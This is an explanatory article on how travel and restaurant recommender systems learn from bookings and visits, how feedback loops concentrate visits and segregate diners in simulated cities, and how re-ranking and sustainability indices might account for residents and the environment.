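# Aligning travel recommender systems with residents, providers and environmental limits

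## How does a travel recommender learn, and whose interests are missing from what it learns?

A travel recommender system is software that chooses and ranks options for a traveller, such as cities, flights, hotels, restaurants or whole itineraries, usually by predicting what the traveller will click, book or visit. Its suggestions also affect people who never use it, especially residents of the places it recommends, and the natural environment there. Researchers trying to align these systems study how recommendations can account for these effects as well as the traveller's wishes.

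### From a logged click to a ranked list

When someone in Seoul opens Airbnb's homepage without logging in, the search bar suggests a few destinations. Airbnb's older model had no data on such visitors, so it showed them all the same fixed list of globally popular places. *Proximity Features* (Jiang, Thangamani and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which Airbnb launched in March 2026. The new model estimates the visitor's location from their IP address, looks up what a group of roughly 1,000 nearby users have viewed and booked, and uses those records to predict which destinations the visitor is likely to book. The visitor in Seoul now sees places like Jeju Island and Osaka.

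If Osaka is chosen, a second model ranks the homes there. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how that model learns. The platform logs an event when a guest opens a listing's page, asks to book or leaves a review, when a host accepts a request, and when anyone cancels or contacts customer service. Page views make up almost 98% of these events. A search retrieves the listings that fit the place and dates, often tens of thousands out of more than eight million. For training, each retrieved listing is labelled 1 if the guest booked it within seven days of the search and 0 if not. These labels are the training signal, the recorded behaviour from which the system learns what counts as a good recommendation.

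The model gives every listing $i$ a score $z_i$, which it computes from the guest's history, the search and the listing's features. Training then adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_b}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z_i}}$$

Here $b$ is the listing that the guest booked and $n$ is the number of listings in the search. (If the guest booked several, the loss is averaged over them.) The fraction turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and $b$'s share is the predicted probability that the guest books $b$. For example, three listings with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the guest booked the first listing and 2.41 if the guest booked the last. Each training step raises the score of the booked listing and lowers the others, most of all those with large shares. In a live search, the site shows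 the listings in order of score.

Before a release, engineers check offline accuracy, which is how well the system predicts past behaviour that they held back from training. The common measure is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit the higher the right item is ranked. With a single booked listing at rank $r$, NDCG equals $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. On bookings from the nine days after the training period, the new Airbnb model improved NDCG by 1.48% over its predecessor. Airbnb regards a 0.3% improvement as significant. In the three-week live trial that followed, the number of guests with at least one uncancelled booking rose by 0.55%, and nights booked rose by 0.82%.

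Offline accuracy can be misleading even about the traveller's own interests. When Zha and colleagues updated guests' histories in real time instead of once a day, offline accuracy rose by more than 5% but the live results did not improve. The model had mostly been showing guests homes they had already looked at. Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Point of Interest Recommendation* that a system can also easily achieve high accuracy by suggesting famous places, because these are the easiest to predict. (A point of interest is a single place to visit, such as a museum or a restaurant.) This leads to popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular options more than users' own preferences warrant. The bias can grow through a feedback loop, in which recommended visits become training data.

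Airbnb's fixed list was a clear case of popularity bias, which the new destination model reduced. Jiang and colleagues found that the new model recommended places such as Kuala Lumpur and Dubai, which the old one rarely had. They judged it by bookings, which rose by 0.16% overall and by 0.33% among first-time bookers. They report no measure of how Jeju is affected when more people in Seoul see it recommended. Booking figures don't measure whether a less famous destination has room for extra visitors or has less room than a famous one.

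### The parties and the traces they leave

Four parties have a stake in a list like this. Banerjee, Banik and Wörndl (2023), in *A review on individual and multistakeholder fairness in tourism recommender systems*, illustrate them with a hotel search. The traveller wants a suitable hotel. The hotels, as providers, want a fair amount of exposure, which is the attention a provider receives from being shown, usually weighted by position in the list. The platform wants commission and long-term relationships with both travellers and hotels. The fourth party is society, for which they name city authorities, municipal councils and destination managers (public or semi-public bodies that promote a place to visitors and manage their numbers). These bodies represent residents imperfectly, since a destination manager whose job is to attract visitors may want more of them than residents do.

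Researchers were slow to consider the fourth party and have given it several names. In *Beyond Personalization* (2019), Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues criticised the "single-minded focus on the user" in academic work. The same year, in *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness*, Abdollahpouri and Burke introduced the term "side stakeholder" for a party that neither receives recommendations nor supplies the recommended items, but is affected by the recommendations. Their example was the courier who delivers the meals Uber Eats recommends. They called fairness towards such parties S-fairness. They also counted the platform as a side stakeholder when it pursues goals such as profit, so their term is broader than "third party", the usual word for outsiders.

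Ashmi Banerjee, a computer scientist in Munich, kept the abbreviation and changed the word behind it. Her doctoral project, *Fairness and Sustainability in Multistakeholder Tourism Recommender Systems* (2023), introduced "societal fairness" for those who take no part in the system, such as residents who face dearer housing, pollution and traffic. *Modeling Sustainable City Trips* (2024) counts the environment among them too. The change of word moved the idea a long way from the courier, who at least has an account with the platform and a record of deliveries. (The other abbreviations shifted as well: "P-fairness" concerns providers in Abdollahpouri and Burke's paper and platforms in the review by Banerjee, Banik and Wörndl.)

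*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) uses "third-party stakeholders" for people who do not interact directly with a system but have an interest in it or are affected by it. It uses a separate term, "downstream" stakeholders, for people affected by the user's choice, such as children given books that a system recommended to their teacher. Residents of a tourist city fit both descriptions, and are called "third parties" here in both roles.

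The effect on residents is an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, make the same connection for driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Tourism's externalities can be welcome, as when visitors keep a village shop open. Overtourism, by contrast, occurs when visitors are so many, or so concentrated in one place or season, that they damage residents' lives, the environment or the visit itself. Banerjee, Banik and Wörndl name Venice, Barcelona, Rome and Dubrovnik as cities struggling with it, and list cheap flights, social media and home-sharing platforms among its causes.

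It is harder to say how much recommender systems add to those causes. In *Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism*, Müllner, Schreuer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 publications from tourism management and computer science. They argue that algorithms often unintentionally steer tourists in ways that harm local communities and the environment. But their review compares how the two fields think about fairness and does not estimate how much of the crowding comes from software.

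The training data cover these parties very unevenly. Travellers supply most of the record, but Zha and colleagues trained only on guest histories that contained a booking, about 5% of the data, so people who looked without booking had no influence on the labels. The platform needs no record because it chooses the label, and it picks bookings, which it earns money from. Zha and colleagues call good ranking "a triple win for guests, hosts, and the platform", and those are the parties the objective covers.

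A travel platform has only partial data on providers. It records a host's prices, occupancy, reviews, cancellations and accepted requests, and it can also learn from the requests that hosts turn down. It has far less data on a host whose home rarely appears near the top of the results, because few people open the page and there is little activity to record. In the log, a home that nobody wants can look much like one that nobody has seen. Researchers outside the companies have even less data. Burke and colleagues note that typical research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone but the consumer, so it is hard even to calculate realistically how revenue is distributed among providers.

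The data a travel recommender learns from doesn't record people's lives as residents, even though some datasets include many locals. Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory*, observe that in the public data from check-in apps such as Foursquare, on which researchers still rely, users mostly check in around their home city. A check-in at a café still records only a customer's visit, not the customer's rent, the noise under the window or the bus that was too full to board. Residents could supply that information, but no step of the pipeline involves asking them.

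The environment produces no user data or survey responses, so its interests can enter a recommender only through human choices. For a lagoon, for example, somebody has to decide which properties to measure, take the readings, and then judge how much a given change matters.

### Why a better model of the traveller does not repair the gap

More bookings data or a stronger model would not supply the missing information, even if prediction became perfect. The loss above is lowest when each listing's share equals the true probability that the guest will book it. Suppose a guest is equally likely to book two flats in Osaka, one in a purpose-built block and the other in a house whose owner has just evicted the long-term tenants. Both flats get the same score because no term in the formula differs between them, and that score is correct as a prediction of bookings.

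Adding information about residents to the model does not help either, as long as it is still trained to predict bookings. Airbnb's previous ranking model already used around 900 features, including occupancy patterns, and a measure of local crowding or rising rents could be added to them. The model would use that measure to the extent that it helps predict bookings. If guests tend to book in crowded districts, the model would then rank listings in those districts higher.

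Residents' interests do have one way in, through the traveller's own concern for them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, make the necessary distinction. A person's utility, the number that stands for how much an outcome is worth to that person, can be purely "local", covering only the quality of the recommendations received, or it can include how others fare. In symbols, let a traveller's utility be

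$$U = E + cR$$

where $E$ is the traveller's own enjoyment, $R$ is the effect on residents and $c$ is how much the traveller cares about them. Take a trip with $E = 5$ and $R = -20$, and a traveller with $c = 0.1$. The trip is worth $5 - 2 = 3$ to the traveller, so a system that models this person perfectly will recommend it, although the two effects together come to $-15$. Better data would pin down the 0.1 more precisely. They could not turn it into the 1 that equal weight for residents would require.

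There is some evidence that $c$ is above zero. In *Multistakeholder Recommender Systems in Tourism*, Balakrishnan and Wörndl (2021) ran a user study with simulated recommendations built on Airbnb listings and found that participants were sensitive to the interests of other parties. A simulation cannot show how much of that sensitivity would remain when people spend their own money. Bookings would understate it, because guests who would rather not displace a tenant can act on that preference only if the page shows which flats have displaced one. Stray, Halevy and colleagues similarly warn against treating behaviour as true preference, because people may be uninformed or may want something that nobody offers.

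Because travellers also dislike crowds, a system that served them very well would spare residents some of the problems both groups feel, such as packed squares and two-hour queues. It would not spare residents higher rents, which visitors never pay. Even its effect on crowding would be limited, since each traveller minds the crowd already there but has little reason to mind adding one more person to it. Residents also travel, but their bookings don't tell the system what they want for their own city. When someone from Osaka books a week in Rome, the system learns what she wants from Rome and nothing about what she wants for Osaka.

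### Aligning with the user and aligning with everyone affected

AI research commonly defines "alignment" in relation to a system's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Stray and colleagues (2021) define the value alignment problem as ensuring that a system's behaviour matches the principal's values. The obvious principal for a travel recommender is the traveller, but even this narrow form of alignment is hard to achieve, because clicks and bookings are a poor guide to what people value and the platform is a second principal whose wishes may differ. Bellogín and colleagues (2026) note that commission-based recommendations strain travellers' trust. The same conflict can arise with AI assistants, which Bellogín and colleagues describe as fast becoming the place where travellers begin to plan.

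The 2021 paper also defines "recommender alignment", the wider problem of fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. This is the sense of alignment that matters for residents. Aligning with everyone affected requires finding out what many people want, rather than just one traveller, and then deciding how much each of them counts when their wishes conflict.

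For that second step Stray, Halevy and colleagues turn to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. Its central device is a social welfare function, a rule that takes the utility of every party and returns a single number for the system to maximise. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

$$W = w_T U_T + w_P U_P + w_R U_R$$

with one weight each for travellers, providers and residents, and further terms for any other party. They see two obstacles. People's utilities are difficult to establish, partly because those who expect to gain from an answer may shade it. And no neutral procedure exists for choosing the outcomes that enter the sum or the people whose preferences count, so designers cannot avoid a moral decision by handing it to a formula. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) takes up this second obstacle and calls it urgent to consider who is involved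 in identifying a recommender's social objectives. A platform that trains on bookings alone has made the decision too, by setting $w_R$ to zero.

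## What happens to places when a recommender learns only from visits?

Because a recommender's suggestions shape the visits it later learns from, its effects on places can build up over time.

### How a small lead grows

Restaurant apps are a clear example of this feedback loop because people eat out often and the record of visits grows quickly. The app ranks nearby restaurants. The user picks one, usually from near the top of the list, and the phone logs the visit. At the end of the week, the platform retrains the model on the log, which now includes visits that the model's own ranking prompted. The app then uses the retrained model to produce new rankings.

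Suppose two equally good cafés share 100 visits a week, 52 for the first and 48 for the second. If the app sent people to each café in proportion to last week's visits, the split would stay at about 52 to 48. A ranked list usually widens the gap, because the café at the top gets more attention than its small lead warrants. If each café's visits next week are proportional to the square of its visits this week, the first café gets $52^2/(52^2+48^2)$, or 54%, of the visits. In the following weeks it gets 58%, 65%, 78%, 93% and 99%. The squaring rule is invented, but any power above 1 eventually gives the first café nearly all the visits, and higher powers do so sooner.

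A place with very few visits can drop out of the data. Suppose the platform trains on the last four months of visits, and a new noodle bar had three visits in October. The app lists twenty places, and the noodle bar isn't among them. If everyone nearby follows the app, nobody goes there from November to February. By March the October visits are too old to count, so a model that scores places by recent visits has no data for recommending the noodle bar. The bar needs a new visit to reappear in the data, but the app won't send anyone there.

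This process is slower in real cities because restaurants fill up, people won't cross town for lunch, and many ignore the app. Researchers have to account for these limits to find out how much concentration remains.

### More variety for each person, less across the city

Outsiders cannot observe this feedback loop on a real platform, because only the company knows what it recommended and who followed the advice. Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) therefore simulated it in *The urban impact of AI*. They used 166,306 check-ins by 1,083 Foursquare users at 23,459 New York venues in 2012 and 2013. They trained a recommender on the first 210 days and replayed the remaining 94. For each real visit in those 94 days, the simulation kept the person and the kind of venue, such as a restaurant, but chose the specific venue again.

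The researchers varied the adoption rate, the probability that a person follows the recommender on a given visit. When people followed it, they picked from a short list of high-scoring venues within a realistic distance. Otherwise, they either returned to a familiar place or explored a new one. The probability of exploring was $0.6 \times S^{-0.21}$, where $S$ is the number of places the person had already visited, so someone with 10 places explored 37% of the time and someone with 50 did so 26% of the time. Every simulated week, the researchers retrained the recommender on the original log plus all the simulated visits.

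They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every venue gets the same number of visits and approaches 1 when a single venue gets them all. Four cafés with 70, 10, 10 and 10 visits have a Gini of 0.45. The researchers calculated it for each person's visits and for everyone's visits combined.

The individual Gini fell while the citywide Gini rose, and the effect was strongest with MultiVAE, a neural network that predicts visits from patterns in people's histories. The average individual Gini fell from about 0.2 without a recommender to about 0.09 when everyone always followed MultiVAE, so people divided their visits more evenly among the places they went to. The citywide Gini rose by about 47%, to 0.7.

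A small example shows how a recommender can lead each person to visit more places while concentrating everyone's visits on fewer. Ten people each eat ten dinners at their own corner restaurant, so ten restaurants get ten visits each. Then they all start using an app, and each person spreads ten dinners evenly over the same five famous restaurants. Everyone now eats at five places instead of one, but the five famous restaurants get all 100 dinners and the corner restaurants get none.

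Something similar happened in the New York simulation. In the original log, the most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of all pairs of a person and a place they had visited. The same tenth accounted for 57% of the places that people tried for the first time under MultiVAE. Much of the new variety in each person's week therefore came from the same popular places. *The Urban Impact of AI* (Mauro and Pappalardo, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also found that the fifty most active users' visits became more alike as adoption of MultiVAE rose. The main results were much the same in Tokyo, and when the model retrained daily instead of weekly.

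The gain in individual variety may not last. Mauro and colleagues compared simulations with different adoption rates but did not follow people through time. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) did both in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, using data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening to simulate two years with monthly retraining. By the end, people who relied more on recommendations often had more varied consumption than people who relied on them less. But individual variety fell month after month at every adoption rate tested, including zero, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. Part of the decline may come from how the simulated people choose without recommendations, since they too favour popular and familiar items.

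How much a recommender concentrates visits also depends heavily on its algorithm. ItemKNN, an older method, suggests places whose visitors overlap with those of places the person already goes to. In New York it slightly reduced concentration, by about 7% at full adoption. Mauro and colleagues do not firmly explain why it differed from MultiVAE, and the ranking of algorithms does not carry over to other kinds of data. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated films, music and shopping, and found that the same kind of network as MultiVAE recommended an unusually wide range of items. A platform therefore has to test an algorithm on its own data rather than rely on results from elsewhere.

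### Four metropolitan areas over three years

The New York simulation leaves two gaps. Its comparison case is a city with no recommender at all, so it cannot separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the first ranking. Its venues also never fill up. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, addressed both. (Mauro and Pappalardo worked on this study too, and Pappalardo on the one with Amazon and Last.fm data, so the evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers.)

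Weng and colleagues used phone location data from October 2016 to March 2017 to simulate 4,000 residents each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 in Chicago, with equal numbers from four income groups. The data contain no personal incomes, so the researchers assigned each resident the income group of their home neighbourhood. The simulation kept the dates and durations of all the residents' real trips and changed only where they ate. It repeated each resident's six-month schedule to cover about three years.

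For each food trip, the recommender listed the 20 highest-scoring venues that were within a realistic distance and still had room. A venue was full for the week once it had received 1.5 times the visits that the same residents actually made to it in the matching week. In the main setting, residents always chose from the list. The recommender retrained each week on the previous four months of visits. As a control, the researchers repeated every simulation with a recommender trained once at the start and never updated.

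They then counted the food venues that had visits in the first four months but that no simulated resident had visited in the latest three. With weekly retraining, between 21% and 71% of venues were unvisited by the final six months, depending on the algorithm and the area. With a single training, the range was 5% to 30%. The part due to retraining is

$$\frac{U_{\text{in}} - U_{\text{out}}}{U_{\text{in}}}$$

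where $U_{\text{in}}$ is the unvisited share with retraining and $U_{\text{out}}$ the share without it. In Boston, an algorithm called UR-POI, which recommends the places that a person already visits most, left 45.8% of venues unvisited with retraining and 15.1% without. Retraining therefore accounts for $(45.8 - 15.1)/45.8$, or 67%, of the loss. Across all areas and algorithms the figure was between 55% and 75%. When the simulated residents of Boston chose at random among the venues within reach, only 3% went unvisited, so distance and full restaurants explain little of the loss.

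Weng and colleagues' term for this, "venue disappearance", overstates what they measured. The simulated residents are a small sample of each area's diners. The data include between 65,525 and 290,977 other people per area, whose visits the simulation leaves unchanged. A venue that no simulated resident visits may still have plenty of customers, and the study cannot show how many venues would close.

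The loss was heaviest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with. The odds that a venue went unvisited were 48% lower when activity in its neighbourhood was one standard deviation higher, but only about 8% lower when neighbourhood income was one standard deviation higher.

### The most accurate algorithm segregated people most

A restaurant recommendation also affects the other people in the room, including those who never opened the app. This is an externality, and Weng and colleagues measured one form of it, the mix of incomes that people encounter when they eat out. For each resident they calculated

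$$S = \frac{2}{3}\big(|p_1 - 0.25| + |p_2 - 0.25| + |p_3 - 0.25| + |p_4 - 0.25|\big)$$

where $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the shares of the four income groups among the people at the venues that the resident visits, weighted by the time everyone spends there. The result is 0 if the four groups are equally present and 1 if the resident only ever meets one group. Someone whose company is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from the four groups scores 0.27, close to the real Boston average of 0.29.

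The table below shows the results for Boston. Its accuracy column gives NDCG from a standard offline test, in which each algorithm learned from the first four months of visits and predicted those in the last two.

| Algorithm | Ranks venues by | Offline accuracy | Income segregation | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | the person's own visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
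| ItemKNN | overlap with the person's usual venues | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| UserKNN | the visits of similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | where everyone goes next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |
| Real visits | – | – | 0.291 | – | – |

In all four metropolitan areas, the more accurate an algorithm was, the more it segregated people. UR-POI was the most accurate and left people 15% to 21% more segregated than they really were. People tend to return to the same places, so recommending those places predicts their visits well but also keeps them among the same people. Retraining strengthened the effect and accounted for about three quarters of the segregation that UR-POI added. In Boston, the segregation score of the poorest quarter of residents, already the most segregated, rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

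Four algorithms are limited evidence for a general law about accuracy. Their order held in every simulation, though, and in Boston it also held for parks and other outdoor venues. The explanation based on habit is more convincing than the pattern alone, and it applies most directly to UR-POI.

By sending everyone to the same places, UserKNN mixed income groups better than real life does but left the most venues unvisited in every area. Under UserKNN and Markov, residents' visits overlapped 4.4 to 6.2 times as much as they did in reality. Visits also converged in the New York simulation, where, at full adoption of MultiVAE, the fifteen people who crossed paths with the most others almost all crossed paths with one another. The same algorithm could therefore increase a city's social mixing and cause it to lose neighbourhood restaurants, and a single measure would capture only one of these effects.

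Random choice did best on both measures, with a segregation score of 0.163 in Boston and almost no unvisited venues. But few people would want an app that picks restaurants at random, so these measures cannot be the only test either.

### A boost for quieter venues

Weng and colleagues then tried a remedy that a platform could add without replacing its algorithm. It is a form of re-ranking, which means reordering a finished list to serve a further goal, and it adapts an earlier method for fairer exposure among providers. They call it "tail-boost", after the long tail of less popular venues. Each venue within reach gets a new score, equal to

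$$(1-\lambda)\,m + \lambda\,q$$

Here $m$ is the algorithm's own score for the venue and $q$ is a bonus for having few recent visitors, equal to $1/\log(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of residents who visited the venue in the previous four months. The researchers rescale both $m$ and $q$ to run from 0 to 1 among the venues in question. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the boost. With natural logarithms, the bonus before rescaling is 1.44 for a venue with no recent visitors, 0.40 for one with ten and 0.22 for one with a hundred, so the boost is largest for venues that are close to dropping out of the data.

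Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.35 and the algorithm's top match is also the busiest restaurant in the area. That restaurant has $m = 1$ and $q = 0$, so it scores 0.65. The quietest restaurant has $q = 1$. If its $m$ is 0.5, it scores $0.65 \times 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.675$ and moves just ahead. If the algorithm rates it a poor match, with an $m$ of 0.1, it scores 0.415 and stays well below.

Moving quiet venues up makes the list less accurate at predicting where people went in the past, so for each algorithm in Boston, the researchers used the strongest simulated boost that reduced offline accuracy by no more than 15%. The number of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%. Under UR-POI it fell by 58%, which would bring the unvisited share from 45.8% to about 19%. Segregation fell by 7% under UR-POI, 14% under ItemKNN and 4% under UserKNN, but rose by 1% under Markov. UR-POI still left people 13% more segregated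 than they really were. These figures come from one simulation per algorithm, although repeated simulations at other strengths also showed large falls in unvisited venues.

Such a remedy might send people to places where they feel out of place. To check, Weng and colleagues measured the share of each person's venues where people from the same income group accounted for at least half of the other visitors' time. Within the 15% budget, this share fell only under ItemKNN, by about 8%. The measure is a rough proxy for comfort, since nobody asked the residents how they felt.

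Tail-boost worked by changing which venues were near the top of the list, not merely by making people's choices more random. When the researchers kept the new order but gave each position its original probability of selection, the number of unvisited venues fell at least as much as before.

They also tested xQuAD, an established re-ranking method that matches the share of less popular places in a person's recommendations to their share in that person's history. In Boston it changed the number of unvisited venues by between −8.7% and +0.9%. Less popular venues make up a small part of almost everyone's past visits, so xQuAD recommends few of them. If one in ten of a person's past visits was to a quiet venue, a list of twenty would include about two. Together, the lists send too few people to quiet venues to keep them in the data. By contrast, tail-boost raises the same venues for everyone,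 whatever their history.

Holzleitner and colleagues found, however, that xQuAD reduced popularity bias throughout a long simulation with film ratings when they gave it a high weight. On sparser data, its effect was often weak.

### Why an accuracy test would reject the remedy

A platform that chose its system by offline accuracy alone would reject tail-boost. The test compares recommendations with visits that people made before the system could influence them. It therefore counts the full loss of accuracy from moving a quiet restaurant up the list but misses the benefit, which arises only when people go there and their visits keep the restaurant in the data, so that the next model can recommend it again. For the same reason, the test misses the 55% to 75% of venue losses that come from retraining.

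The test would also rule out replacing UR-POI with ItemKNN, a change with a much smaller loss of accuracy. It reduces offline accuracy by only 4% to 5%, and it lowered both segregation and the number of unvisited venues in all four areas. Holzleitner and colleagues saw a related pattern with films and shopping, where some of the most accurate algorithms recommended a narrow range of items.

Weng and colleagues call tail-boost's loss of accuracy modest, but a platform might not agree. Airbnb's engineers regard a 0.3% gain in the same measure as significant, and tail-boost at the strengths above lowers it by 11% to 15%. But much of the accuracy measured here comes from recommending places people already go, and diners have little need for an app to find a restaurant they visit every week. A live trial could show whether diners would welcome the quieter restaurants. Offline accuracy cannot,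 and neither can the simulation, because its residents follow every suggestion and never give up on an app that has become less useful to them.

Weng and colleagues recommend that platforms and auditors simulate the loop with real movement data before such a trial, and report segregation and unvisited venues alongside accuracy. Measuring accuracy inside the loop is still an open problem, because the recommendations change the visits that a model would have to predict.

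### From residents eating out to tourists

The highest figures in this research come from the main setting, where residents follow the app on every food trip, which real people do not do. When Weng and colleagues lowered adoption in Boston to between 25% and 75%, the algorithms still ranked the same by segregation, but fewer venues went unvisited under each. The range of 21% to 71% is therefore better treated as the result of very strong reliance on an app than as a forecast. Neither city simulation lets a restaurant respond by advertising or cutting prices.

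Neither study is about tourists. Weng and colleagues selected people with at least 200 recorded visits in six months, who are almost certainly locals. A first-time visitor has no habits in the city, so an algorithm like UR-POI would have nothing to recommend. The system would have to rely on other people's visits, which is what drew people to the same places in these simulations. This suggests that concentration could be stronger among tourists, but simulations of tourists have mostly tested whether redirecting them benefits anyone.

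The results also leave out crowding, the harm that residents of tourist cities complain about most. Weng and colleagues measured how many venues lost their visitors, and the capacity limit in their main setting stopped any venue from becoming very crowded. In Boston they also ran the simulation without the limit, but they again reported segregation and unvisited venues rather than crowding. The results show how an app might take customers away from a restaurant, but not how it might affect the queue outside a popular restaurant for the people who live above it.

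## How can the interests of people who leave no clicks be measured?

A platform needs data from outside its own log to measure that queue or anything else that residents experience. Some of this data already exists. Tourist offices count visitors, property websites record rents, and some cities poll their residents about tourism.

### Visitors, capacity and seasons

An obvious way to measure pressure on a place is to compare its visitor numbers with its capacity. San Juan de Gaztelugatxe, a chapel on an islet off the Basque coast of Spain, is a good test case because an appearance in *Game of Thrones* in July 2017 quickly made it famous. *A Game of Throngs* (Batalha and Viviens, 2026) reports that it had 82,589 visitors in 2016 and 727,995 in 2019. The Basque government introduced online booking in 2018 and later capped visits at 1,500 a day. The 2019 total averages almost 2,000 a day, well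 over that later limit.

Visitors are easy to count where there is a gate or a booking system. A city has neither, and records from hotels and holiday flats miss day visitors. Batalha and Viviens estimate that the series raised overnight stays in Bakio, the village next to the chapel, by 50%, while visits to the chapel rose almost ninefold. A recommender that used only overnight stays would have missed most of the increase in visits.

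Capacity is harder to establish than the count. A daily limit could depend on the width of the causeway, the wear on the steps or the patience of Bakio's 2,900 residents, and each would give a different number. Nor does a count show who gains and who loses. To find that out, Batalha and Viviens compared Bakio with a weighted combination of other municipalities chosen to resemble it before 2017. Jobs in tourism increased, but losses in other sectors largely cancelled them out. House prices rose faster than in the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that locals were pushed out, and arrivals from abroad roughly doubled. (Their job figures by sector come from December, so they leave out work that exists only in summer.)

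Seasonality is a related measure, which records how unevenly visits are spread over the year. Researchers usually calculate it from monthly arrivals with the Gini coefficient, the same measure of concentration that Mauro and colleagues applied to venues in New York:

$$G = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)$$

Here the $n$ periods run from the quietest to the busiest, $x_i$ is the share of periods up to the $i$-th, and $y_i$ is the share of the year's visitors who came in those periods. If the four seasons bring 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of visitors, $G$ is 0.25. If every month brings the same number, $G$ is 0, so a city that is steadily overcrowded all year gets the same score as one with a steady but manageable number of visitors. Residents might disagree about whether a low score is good, since a waiter may want work in January and a neighbour may want one quiet month.

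### An index for city trips

A recommender that ranks cities needs to put such measures together. In *Modeling Sustainable City Trips*, Ashmi Banerjee and four colleagues did this for 200 European cities. Their index depends on where the traveller starts and the month of travel, and a lower value is meant to indicate less harm to residents and the environment:

$$\text{Index} = 0.281\,Z + 0.334\,P + 0.385\,S$$

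$Z$ stands for the journey, $P$ for the city's popularity and $S$ for seasonal demand. Each has its own formula:

$$Z = 0.352\,(\text{travel time}) + 0.218\,(\text{emissions}) + 0.431\,(\text{cost})$$

$$P = 0.469\,(\text{attractions}) + 0.325\,(\text{reviews}) + 0.206\,(\text{image searches})$$

$$S = 0.443\,G_{\text{visitors}} + 0.557\,G_{\text{prices}}$$

The researchers rescaled the components of $Z$ and $P$ from 0 to 1. They estimated emissions by multiplying the journey's length by a fixed rate per kilometre, which was 24 grams of CO₂ equivalent for trains, 96 for cars and 75 to 155 for planes, with the highest rate for flights under 500 km. A 600 km trip produces about 14 kg by train, 58 kg by car and 72 kg by plane, including the 9% they added to flights for detours and delays. These figures exclude the hotel, food and any damage at the destination.

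Attraction and review counts come from Tripadvisor, and search data from Google Trends. For seasonal demand, the researchers used monthly arrivals from TourMIS, a database of tourism statistics, and nightly prices from Inside Airbnb, an independent site that collects data from public listings. They had arrivals for about 65 cities and prices for only 45, so the full index can cover at most 45 of the 200 cities.

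The weights come from a survey of 200 Europeans who had listed travel as a hobby on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Respondents rated how important each factor was when they chose a trip, and the researchers turned the average ratings into weights. The weights therefore reflect what matters to travellers rather than how much harm each factor does to anyone else.

Emissions make up only about 6% of the index (0.281 × 0.218), while the traveller's own time and money make up 22%. Suppose a train is the cleanest way to make a journey but also the slowest and most expensive, and a plane is the fastest and cheapest but the dirtiest. The train gets a $Z$ of 0.78 and the plane 0.22, so the plane oddly counts as the better choice for society. The index also treats a city's popularity as harm, yet the number of attractions adds most to the popularity score because travellers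 rated attractions as more important than reviews or image searches.

In the seasonal part, $G_{\text{visitors}}$ is a single value for the whole year, so it cannot distinguish a busy month from a quiet one. Only $G_{\text{prices}}$ changes from month to month, and it measures how much prices vary within the month, not how high they are or how many people come. Barcelona's value is 0.108 in February and 0.008 in July, its lowest of the year. The index therefore rates July as a better month to visit than February, although the researchers' own data show that European tourism is busier in summer.

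Banerjee's team then showed another 200 European residents a sample page of July trips from Munich, with a score out of 100 beside each city. Asked whether the scores helped them make informed decisions, 30% agreed and 32% disagreed. The researchers suggest that some participants may not have understood the idea. The results for two other statements combine neutral answers with agreement, giving 72% for the statement that the scores reflected sustainability accurately and 84% for the statement that lower scores made a city more appealing. The participants were judging as travellers, and nobody asked people in the listed cities whether the scores matched life there.

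The components are more useful separately. The difference between 14 kg and 72 kg of emissions is clear without any weighting, and the researchers themselves propose letting users sort cities by emissions, popularity or season.

### Where locals eat

An index for whole cities cannot help a recommender choose between two restaurants on the same street. In *Sustainable Tourism through Locality-Aware Recommendations*, Çelik, Banerjee and Wörndl (2026) developed a measure for individual venues, using 687,289 Yelp reviews of 5,852 restaurants in Philadelphia. They calculated the share of each reviewer's reviews that were of places in Philadelphia. A restaurant's raw score $p$ is the average of these shares among its reviewers.

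An average of three people is unreliable, so they pulled it towards the city's norm:

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{m\,p + s\,p_{\text{city}}}{m + s}$$

Here $m$ is the number of reviewers, $p_{\text{city}}$ is the city average across all restaurants, and $s$, set to 5, controls how strongly a restaurant's score is pulled toward that average. If the city average is 0.6, a restaurant with a raw score of 0.9 ends up at 0.71 with three reviewers and 0.90 with three hundred. The last step expresses the result as a distance above or below the city average.

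Locality was almost unrelated to popularity (correlation 0.027), but a standard ranking by popularity and distance still favoured restaurants that outsiders use. Only 4% of its top-ten places were more local than the city's norm. When Çelik and colleagues gave locality a weight of 0.2 in the ranking, this share rose to 50% and offline accuracy fell by 27%. At a weight of 0.4, the share reached 99%, but accuracy fell by 93% and the recommendations were concentrated on fewer places, covering less than a third as many restaurants as before.

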